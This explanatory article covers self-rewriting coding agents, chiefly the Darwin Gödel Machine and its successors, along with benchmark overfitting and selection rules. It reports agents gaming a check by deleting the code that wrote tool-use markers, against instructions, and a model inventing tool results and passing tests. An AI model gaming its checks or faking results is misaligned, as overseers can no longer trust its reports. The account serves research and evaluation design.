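# Can self-improving AI agents outgrow fixed benchmarks through open-endedness?

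## Self-rewriting agents and the scores that steer them

A self-improving AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to change its own code, then tries out the changed versions and continues from some of them. Most of these agents are coding agents, which fix bugs and add features in software. Researchers start with coding agents because an agent consists largely of code, so one that gets better at editing code may also get better at editing itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an assumption behind the system of that name.

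*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves in response to their own experience, 75 of which first appeared in 2026. It reports that 99 of the methods learn from the outcome of running code, such as a passed or failed test, and only five learn from the judgement of human developers. People mostly influence the process earlier, when they choose the tests. Critics conclude that such an agent can only raise a score that somebody else defined. Researchers in open-endedness, who study processes that keep producing things both new and learnable, think self-improvement could continue without a fixed target.

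### A frozen model inside a scaffold

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what text the model produces. Σ is the scaffold, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions (prompts), the memory, the tools for reading and changing files, and the control logic that decides when the model runs and what happens to its output. Many papers use "harness" for much the same thing. In most self-rewriting systems the model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, so after t rounds the agent is (θ, Σₜ) and any improvement has to come from Σ.

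*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) starts from a scaffold consisting only of a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs some tests on it, and retries once. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the frozen model, this scaffold solved 81.2% of 100 short Python exercises, and the scaffold at the end of the search solved 87.0%. Both figures are averages over twelve runs that typically differed from one another by two or three points, so the gain is modest but probably real.

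Oversight rules for AI self-improvement often focus on whether anyone has retrained the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that this check is incomplete for coding agents, because an agent may become more capable while its weights stay the same.

### One round of rewriting

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice for a language model and its tools, so current systems make the change and then look at the results. One round has four steps, and a small edit that the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself illustrates them. Its starting agent had a file-viewing tool that could only display whole files and cut off output that ran too long.

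The round begins when a second language model reads the log of a task the agent failed, along with the attempted fix and the test results, and writes up one proposed improvement as a bug report. In this round, the improvement was to let the viewer show a chosen range of lines.

The agent then builds the new agent by working on the bug report as it would on any other coding job, except that the code it changes is its own. In this case it gave the viewer an optional setting for the first and last line and wrote a few tests for it. The new agent had the same model and a slightly different scaffold. Zhou and colleagues stress that, unlike a repair to somebody's program, a change to the scaffold alters the agent itself and so affects every task that follows.

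The third step is to evaluate the new agent, typically by giving it a set of programming tasks and counting how many it solves. This step accounts for most of the cost. Ren and colleagues point out that testing M agents on N tasks takes M × N attempts, each of which may involve many calls to the model.

Last, the program discards the new agent, replaces the parent with it, or stores it alongside the parent in an archive of earlier agents from which the search can branch again. Then another round starts. A later rewrite in the same system changed the agent's file-editing tool. The old tool overwrote the whole file, while the new one replaces a single passage and makes no edit if that passage occurs more than once.

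### Objective and yardstick

A benchmark is a finite set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. When a self-rewriting agent's search uses the score to choose which changes to keep or build on, the score is the search's objective. If the score only appears in the published results, it measures the agent's performance but does not affect the search.

The same test suite can steer an agent's development or only measure the result. In one laboratory, the program might run 100 automatically checked programming exercises after every rewrite and pick the highest scorer as the parent of the next round. In another, the program might pick parents some other way, and the researchers would run the exercises once, at the end, to see how far the agent has come. Both laboratories would publish a score on the same exercises, but only in the first would hundreds of small decisions have pushed the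 agent towards those exercises in particular.

Darzi and colleagues use a single benchmark as both objective and yardstick by splitting it. The objective uses 64 of the 164 exercises in HumanEval+, a collection of short Python problems. Of these, 16 train a simple model to predict from an edit's text whether the edit will help. The other 48 steer the search by determining which agents become parents, which four stay in the archive, and which one is the final result. The remaining 100 exercises are the yardstick, used only after the search ends, and the published scores come from them.

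A calculation with their numbers also shows why the split is needed. Suppose a search tries 24 rewritten agents on 48 tasks, and none of the rewrites has any effect, so every agent has the same 82% chance of solving each task. Each agent should solve about 39 tasks, but by luck alone the best of the 24 will on average solve about 44, or 92%. A search that keeps the top scorer and publishes its score would report a ten-point gain even though the agent had not improved. On fresh tasks, the same agent would fall back to about 82%.

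Zhou and colleagues write that benchmark tasks can play three roles in these systems: providing the experience an agent uses to build its changes, selecting among those changes, and measuring final performance. When related tasks serve in more than one role, growing familiarity with the test can be mistaken for general progress. The researchers also consider a random split too weak when tasks share files or typical solutions, and prefer to separate the groups by software project, date or type of bug. By that standard, the 100 held-out exercises are a fairly weak test. They rule out luck on the other 48, but they come from the same collection and provide little evidence about larger programs.

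A benchmark meant only to measure agents can also become an objective without any change to the code. If researchers look at the final score, adjust their design and rerun the search until the score looks good, the held-out tasks are influencing the search through the researchers' choices. Ren and colleagues try to keep measurement and optimization separate by leaving benchmark results out of the search and using them only to report how the finished agents did.

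Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score is a proxy for something people want, and a search that optimises the score will favour any change that raises it, whether or not that change also produces what people want.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this in a side experiment. Their model sometimes wrote out what looked like the use of a tool and its result, including passing tests, when it had not run anything. They set up a search to fix this. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran, and a check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be an imitation. One line of agents scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as trying to strip invented results out of the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by deleting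 the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. The check then found nothing, but the original problem remained. Hiding the checking code from the agents had not prevented this, though the researchers report that such tricks were more frequent when the code was visible.

### Four places where people can fix the goal

People can fix the goal of a self-rewriting loop in four places, and the benchmark covers only the first two.

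- *The tasks.* Someone decides which problems the agent will face, and a skill that none of them calls for earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues used real bug reports from open-source Python projects in one experiment and exercises in six programming languages in another. To save money they tested agents on a subset first, and the first sixty bug reports all came from just two projects, Django and Sphinx.
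- *The scoring.* Someone decides how to turn an answer into a number, and in coding this is usually the share of tasks on which the tests pass. Two repairs can both pass and still differ in speed, security or ease of maintenance, as Zhou and colleagues note. A search that sees only the tests has no reason to prefer the better one.
- *The rule for choosing what to build on.* Scores alone do not settle where the search goes next. One rule may always continue from the top scorer, while another gives weaker agents a chance or adds a bonus for novelty. Ren and colleagues count all of these as forms of what they call "evaluate-and-select", as long as task results influence the choice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine the agents could not edit this rule. The researchers wrote it and kept it fixed, mostly because letting it evolve would have cost far more computing.
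- *The domain and permitted edits.* Someone decides that the agent will write software and not, say, design drugs, and which parts of itself it may rewrite. Usually the scaffold is open to change and the weights are not. The boundary needs care: the marker trick worked because a piece of the scoring machinery sat inside the code that the agent was free to edit.

The edits an agent is permitted to make may limit how far it can improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* claims that an agent that keeps revising its work gains less and less from each round while the set of changes it can make stays the same, and that only a larger set can prevent this. Rewriting the scaffold to add new tools and new ways of dividing up a task might enlarge the set even though the model is frozen. The experiment that would test this hypothesis has been proposed but not run. On one public coding benchmark,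 the gain from each extra round of revision does shrink towards zero, but the tasks still unsolved by then are also fewer and harder, which would produce a similar curve.

A system can be free of human choices in one of these four places and still depend on them entirely in another. It might write its own tasks but leave the scoring to a procedure that a person designed, or revise its scoring while a fixed rule picks the parents. So when researchers describe an agent as having no fixed goal, that description is worth checking against all four.

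In Darzi and colleagues' search, an agent that solved all 48 steering tasks would remain the final answer, because later agents could at best tie it and ties go to the earlier agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine never picks an agent with a perfect score as the next one to rewrite. Such an agent might still have much to improve, but its score could not rise any further, so someone would have to supply a harder benchmark, and later another.

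Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is tied to a single objective, and suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents. Others would replace the score with a search for novelty, a learned sense of what is interesting, or objectives that the system works out for itself. The question is whether any of these removes the goal that people choose or only moves it to another of the four places. If the goal always comes from outside, the loop can go no further than that goal, however good the agent gets at rewriting itself.

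## How the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors choose what to keep

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting step is ordinary coding work. The system differed from earlier ones in its rule for choosing, at the end of each round, which agents to keep in the archive and which one to rewrite next. Several later self-rewriting systems build on it and change this rule in different ways, and one of them also lets the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

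### One round, from parent to archive

Zhang and colleagues start the search with a single coding agent, which they kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. The agent has a frozen model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands in a terminal, and the other displays, creates and overwrites whole files. This agent is the first entry in the archive.

In each round, the search program draws a parent from the archive. A second model, OpenAI's o1, then turns the log of one of the parent's failed tasks into a proposal. The researchers chose o1 for its reasoning. It also receives the parent's code and the hidden tests that decided the result, which the parent has no access to while working on the task. Its instructions ask for one improvement to general coding ability and rule out fixes that would help with only one software project. Hidden answers could in principle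 leak into an agent's code at this step, but the researchers checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of it.

The parent then adds the proposed feature to its own code, which produces a new agent, or child. The child first attempts ten tasks, mainly to test whether it can still edit a codebase. In the main experiment, 51.3% of the new agents kept this ability, and the program discarded the rest. Those that pass attempt another 50 tasks. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200.

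Testing in stages saves money, since testing one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports, cost about $350. Even so, a full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Using fewer tasks also makes the scores noisier. An agent that would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run will, by chance, score below 34% or above 46% on about one in three sets of 60 tasks.

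A child only has to run and be able to edit code to enter the archive, so the archive fills up with agents that scored worse than their parents. Whether any of them contribute to later agents depends on how the program picks parents.

### The formula for picking a parent

Each agent has a score α, the share of tasks it solved, and a number n, which counts its children that can still edit code. The program turns these into a probability in three steps:

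- score term: s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α − α₀))), with λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5
- children term: h = 1 / (1 + n)
- probability of becoming a parent: p = s × h, divided by the sum of s × h over all agents in the archive

The score term is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes through one half when the agent solves 50% of its tasks. The constant λ sets the curve's steepness. The children term halves an agent's chances after its first working child and cuts them to a third of their original value after its second.

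Suppose the archive holds three agents. Agent A has the best score but already has four children, while B and C have none.

| Agent | Score α | Children n | s | h | s × h | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent, even though A scores ten points higher. If A had no children either, the probabilities would be 61% for A, 33% for B and 6% for C. C's probability never drops to zero, although it solves only a fifth of its tasks. The program draws two parents at a time in the SWE-bench experiment and four at a time in the other one, and it may draw the same agent twice.

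Zhang and colleagues call h a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many children an agent has. The formula therefore spreads the search out without measuring how new an agent is, and two nearly identical agents would both receive the full bonus as long as neither had been a parent. Novelty search, a method from open-endedness research, instead compares what the solutions do.

Because the midpoint is fixed at 0.5, differences in score matter less among strong agents. If two agents have the same number of children, one that scores 30% is about 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, but one that scores 90% has almost no advantage over one that scores 80%. In an archive full of strong agents, the program would choose parents mostly by their number of children. This hardly mattered in the original experiments, where scores did not pass 50%.

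### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 new agents on SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked to be solvable, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents in both experiments and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what the same search would reach with the models of late 2026.

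On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and more than doubled on the full set, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both Polyglot sets, so the 50 tasks were no easier than the rest. The best agent scored seven points lower on the full set, probably because of a mixture of luck and fitting to the smaller set. Some of the SWE-bench gain may have the same causes, since that score comes from tasks used in the search. Three repeat runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% on the search tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result on those tasks does not depend on one lucky run.

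The search found better tools for viewing and editing files, and it also changed how the agent works. Later agents make several attempts at a task, take account of earlier attempts, and have another model choose the best answer. On SWE-bench, the best agent it found did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, though proprietary agents were still ahead.

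To find out which parts of the design produced the gains, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always rewrites the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
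| No archive, always rewrites the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent does all the rewriting copies an earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), where an unchanging "meta agent" writes new agents. This version achieved well over half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Most of the progress therefore came from trying many scaffolds and building on the good ones. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better rewrites, added about ten points.

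The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak comparison because it has to build on the latest agent even when the last edit made things worse. The version that always modifies the top scorer is a fairer test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping, and it finished eight to ten points behind the full system. The history of the best SWE-bench agent is consistent with this. Its ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, and a search that always modified the top scorer would probably have abandoned the lineage there.

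These comparisons are limited evidence because Zhang and colleagues give a single score for each weakened version and matched the versions by number of rounds, not by cost. The full system's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement and without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

The version that follows the top scorer imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), uses its best agent so far to make the next improvement. The original did better in its own experiments than the imitation did. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a rise from 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified over 14 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two results aren't directly comparable because the starting agents and task subsets differ, but they make it less certain that a search needs to keep weaker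 agents to get this far. Over the same rounds, the original's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose only from 65% to 67%, and its score for finding symbols in a codebase did not improve.

### Do the improvements carry over?

A scaffold adapted only to one model and one set of tasks should lose its advantage when either changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting different models into the finished agents. On 200 SWE-bench tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the starting agent solved 23.0% and the evolved agent 33.0%.

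On Polyglot the advantage nearly disappeared. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 33.3% of the exercises and the starting agent 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they solved 36.8% and 35.6%. Each gap is about three of the 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues count these results too as evidence that the improvements are general, which seems generous. The Polyglot search may have found ways around weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not have.

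Agents transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, only a little more than the starting agent's 20.0%. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on all of them. The search therefore found some general coding skill, at least for the models it used, but both benchmarks consist of programming tasks with automatic tests.

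### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. One rewrite might add a trick that solves a few more tasks now, while another might reorganise the code in a way that helps only after further edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes this as a mismatch between performance and the potential for self-improvement. It proposes judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all of its descendants.

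*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the resulting selection rule. At each step, the program either has an existing agent attempt one more task or has an agent rewrite itself. It creates a new agent only when the total number of attempts, raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, for example, 100 attempts would allow about 16 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its agents tasks in fixed batches, whereas this program can give more attempts to promising agents.

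To choose which agent to rewrite, the program adds up the successes S and failures F in each agent's whole clade. It then draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters κ(1 + S) and κ(1 + F), and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws fall between 0 and 1 and cluster around the observed success rate, more tightly as results accumulate, so an agent with few results can still win occasionally. The constant κ controls how much the draws vary.

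In an invented example, two agents have three children each. The first agent solved 5 of 10 tasks, but its children together solved only 6 of 30. The second solved 4 of 10, and its children solved 18 of 30. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick the first nearly twice as often as the second, based on the agents' own scores. The clade totals, which combine each agent's results with its children's, are 11 successes and 29 failures for the first agent and 22 successes and 18 failures for the second. With κ = 1, the second agent would win about 99 of 100 draws based on these totals.

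According to a theorem that accompanies the design, a program given the true long-run value of every clade could imitate Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The proof assumes that trials are repeatable and that only the final agent's score on a fixed evaluation matters. In practice, a program has to estimate a clade's value from its existing descendants, which is difficult early in the search when there are hardly any.

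The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this selection rule but changes what an agent sees before it rewrites itself. In the two earlier machines, each edit starts from one failed attempt. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of edits. The first is based on comparing one agent's attempts at several tasks, to separate lasting weaknesses from accidents. The second is based on comparing attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive. They also send agents more often to tasks that some agent has already failed, to provide more attempts to compare.

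With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the starting score is well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best on this benchmark, which suggests that much of any score comes from the model. A score of 96.9% leaves about seven of the 225 exercises unsolved.

### When the improver can rewrite itself

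The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that better coders are also better at rewriting themselves, which is plausible only when the tasks are coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, Jenny Zhang, gives poetry as a counterexample, since an agent that learns to write better poems does not learn to edit its own code by doing so. The paper also identifies a bottleneck in the older design, which is that no agent can change the instructions o1 uses to turn a failure into a proposal.

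A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the code, including its own. The first meta agent gets only an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with access to earlier results and the number of rounds left. The selection formula is nearly the same as before, except that the midpoint is now the average score of the three best agents, so differences in score still matter when scores are high. If the three best agents average 85%, an agent at 90% is about 1.6 times as likely to become a parent as one at 80% with the same number of children.

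Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first tested hyperagents on coding. Over five runs, the typical search raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. They then tried paper review, in which the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. They also tried a robot task, in which the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards that make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

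The scores below are medians over five runs, on test tasks that played no part in the search:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

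The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to submit answers in the right one. Accepting nearly every paper already scores about 49%. Comparisons with the existing reviewer and with the older system after adaptation by hand are more useful. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted system is not statistically significant in either task, but the results do show that the system can do without the human adaptation. Both weakened versions did significantly worse, which supports the earlier finding about the archive in settings far from coding.

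Some edits changed the improvement process itself. In one run, the meta agent created a memory file and noted in it that a recent version was accepting 94% of papers while its accuracy had dropped to 52%. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejection into the next version. Other edits added code that tracks scores across generations or warns when nearly all predictions fall into one class.

To test whether such habits help elsewhere, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents for an unfamiliar kind of task, and record how far the best of these beats the initial one. They call this measure improvement@50, or imp@50. The unfamiliar task was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems in agreement with human experts. For the transfer, they picked hyperagents whose descendants had improved most in the earlier runs, an idea close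 to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's.

The original meta agent and meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine both achieved an imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards achieved 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the best evidence in these papers that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the starting agent scored zero because of its output format, and part of what the evolved meta agents learned may simply be to check for that problem early.

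The transferred hyperagents' advantage was mostly a head start. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the search for 200 rounds and let the meta agent keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. They also report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason.

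### What the agents cannot edit

All of these systems leave some parts out of the agents' reach, and the boundary is not in the same place in each:

| System | What the search can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The agents that solve the tasks | The meta agent, the model, the benchmark |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's entire codebase | The model, the benchmarks, the promotion of the best agent |
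| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The model, o1's instructions, the archive and parent rules, the benchmark |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's architecture and control logic | The model, the clade-based selection rule, the benchmark |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | As for Huxley, plus the kinds of evidence for an edit and the odds of using each |
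| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow | The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the parent rule |

Hyperagents leave the least fixed. A meta agent can even change how many model calls it makes within a round, up to a time limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the remaining parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They say every real system has some fixed limits, if only its hardware and its objective, and leave reducing those limits further to future work.

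In a side experiment, the search began by picking parents at random, and the most recent agent in the archive could rewrite the selection procedure. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known method that adds a bonus to each agent's score, which shrinks the more often the search has used that agent. Later versions added bonuses for diversity or for recent agents, or explored more when progress stalled. The agents couldn't change the evaluator that produced the scores, so they could change how the search pursued its goal but not the goal itself.

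The agents' own rules for choosing parents did not beat the handcrafted formula. Averaged over the paper-review and robot test tasks, the search scored 0.428 with random parents, 0.491 when the agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the handcrafted formula. None of these differences was statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think the agents' rules had become too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

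## Does a fixed benchmark limit what the loop can become?

The critics' argument against self-rewriting agents has three premises:

1. Benchmark scores decide which agents the search builds on.
2. People chose the benchmark and fixed it in advance.
3. A finite benchmark stops providing information once agents have solved it or overfitted to it, which means adapting to its particular tasks without getting better at others.

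The critics conclude that the loop cannot go beyond the benchmark.

Researchers who build self-improving agents largely acknowledge that fixed benchmarks limit them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues describe "the constraint of self-improvement being tied to a single objective". In later work on hyperagents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results come from finite benchmarks with fixed tasks and "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a similar criticism from the designers of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, who say that existing self-improving agents are built on the assumption that a test stays valid however good the agents become.

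These concessions are about what the experiments have shown so far, whereas the critics claim that a fixed benchmark rules out anything more. Their claim also depends on what "beyond the benchmark" means. Agents might gain abilities the benchmark doesn't test, or they might keep improving after solving everything in it. The second is much harder, since a search can't detect an improvement that leaves the score unchanged.

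### How much the score decides

The Darwin Gödel Machine can also choose weak agents as parents, but selection still depends mostly on the benchmark score. Under its formula, an agent that solves none of its tasks is about 75 times less likely to become a parent than one that solves half of them and has the same number of children.

Other systems rely even less on chance. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting an AI research agent. The agent tries to improve a piece of code against a measurable target, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. AIDE² always edits the best agent it has found so far, and replaces that agent only if the rewrite earns a higher grade.

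The premise is therefore close to true, but a score only filters changes that a language model proposes. Those proposals draw on what the model learned in training about good agents, so a rewrite kept for its score may also introduce other qualities, good or bad.

### How fixed the benchmark is

People chose the tasks and the scoring in all of these systems, and sometimes changed them later. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which an agent tried to discover new skills for a robot. During those rounds, people made 113 repairs to the system around the agent, about twice the number of changes the agent got accepted into the skill library. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, remembered or were rewarded for. The agent was the first to diagnose several of the faults. When it declined to work on a supposed gap in the robot's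 skills, it explained why, and the explanation often pointed to a bug, such as a program that used the object finder to look for a "cabinet interior".

The evaluation in that project changed repeatedly, but only people changed it. The paper concludes that an agent proposing changes cannot learn distinctions finer than its evaluators can make, and that it stalls when its inputs stop changing. The paper recommends extending self-improvement to the evaluators and testing them separately.

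AIDE² produced a small example of an agent changing its own evaluation. One task had a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent contained a patch that prevented this, which made the score more accurate. An agent that can repair a scoring script might also be able to alter one to favour itself, so relying on such repairs would be risky.

### Running out of information

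An agent can exhaust a benchmark by solving all of it, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent left half of its SWE-bench tasks unsolved. Zhang and colleagues consider the system inherently limited by its frozen model. The model probably limited it more than the benchmark did.

A better scaffold can raise the model's limit for a while. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives the example of flaky tests, which fail at random and so hide whether a repair works. If an agent writes a script that gets around the problem, all later agents can check repairs that earlier ones could not. In the paper's framework, however, the weights still limit how far this can go. *Dalek* (2026), which reviews earlier work on self-improvement, notes that the model mattered in STOP, a 2024 system whose code-improving program also improves itself. STOP's performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and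 fell with weaker models. A search can therefore stall even when its benchmark still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Stronger models can come close to solving a fixed benchmark, as the Mendel Gödel Machine's 96.9% on Polyglot suggests. A benchmark can also stop being useful long before anyone solves it, because the differences between agents become smaller than the noise in their scores.

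Suppose a search produces 80 agents, as many as in a Darwin Gödel Machine run, and each would solve exactly half of all such tasks in the long run. If each agent attempts 60 tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 points. On average, the highest of the 80 scores will be about 2.4 standard errors above the true score. That agent solves about 39 of its 60 tasks, or 65%, which overstates its ability by 15 points.

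The search then gives this agent 140 more tasks. Its luck doesn't carry over, so it solves about 70 of them. Its combined result is 109 out of 200, or 54.5%, which reduces the overestimate from 15 points to less than five. Counting only the 140 new tasks would remove the overestimate entirely, on average. Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks from the start would take more than three times as many attempts and work less well, because the search would again pick the luckiest agent, and its score would be more than eight points too high.

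The Darwin Gödel Machine retests its leading agents in this way and combines the old and new results, so a little of the luck remains. Its rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to come from luck alone. If all 80 agents had a true pass rate of 20%, the luckiest would score about 33% on 60 tasks and about 24% after the retest.

Luck matters more when the real improvements are small. In the main AIDE² run, seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of about 0.011 each. Some rejected rewrites fell short by 0.004 to 0.007, not much less than that average gain, and Srikanth and colleagues treat those shortfalls as within the noise. They warn that a rewrite accepted by luck becomes the starting point for all later ones and could derail the search. Later rewrites also have to beat its inflated grade.

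Searching for longer makes the problem worse. With 800 equally good agents in the example, the luckiest would score about 20 points above its true ability on 60 tasks. Halving that error would take four times as many tasks. If the search goes on long enough on a benchmark of a given size, the winners will therefore be mostly lucky.

Overfitting is a separate problem, and its size varies. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. In a typical hyperagent run, the corresponding gains were 20 and 18 points, which suggests less overfitting.

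AIDE² reduces overfitting by showing each research agent a public score while it works on a task, then grading it on hidden data. Among the rejected rewrites that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A search without the hidden data might have kept them. The search can still slowly adapt to the hidden data, because it chooses among 99 rewrites by their hidden grades. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that a search can also raise a score without improving the property that the score stands for.

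### Whether the gains carry over

Agents can still get better at tasks outside the benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved somewhat on a second coding benchmark, and two studies from 2026 test more thoroughly whether gains carry over to other tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues selected their research agents on training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for optimisation puzzles, and improving other agents' scaffolds. Each attempt had a fixed budget in dollars, so an agent couldn't raise its grade by spending more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites, and the research agents ran on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The main run took eight days and kept seven of 99 rewrites. Two further runs kept two and four.

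They then tested three of the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search, alongside a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
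| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also clearly beat the human-built agent on the optimisation contests, but its lead was about one standard error on the machine-learning competitions and negligible on the research codebases. The comparison is respectable, though the company ran it and the human-built agent is its own product.

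The first three benchmarks contain new tasks of familiar kinds. Only weather forecasting was an unfamiliar field, and it was tested with one task, attempted three times. In every attempt, the evolved agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable at most once. The large gap in the averages therefore comes from how reliably the agents found one good idea, and a single task is weak evidence about unfamiliar fields in general.

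The search accepted two more rewrites after step 47, but of the four outside benchmarks, only the optimisation contests show a clear further gain. This would be expected if the agent had little more to learn from the selection tasks, although noise could also explain it.

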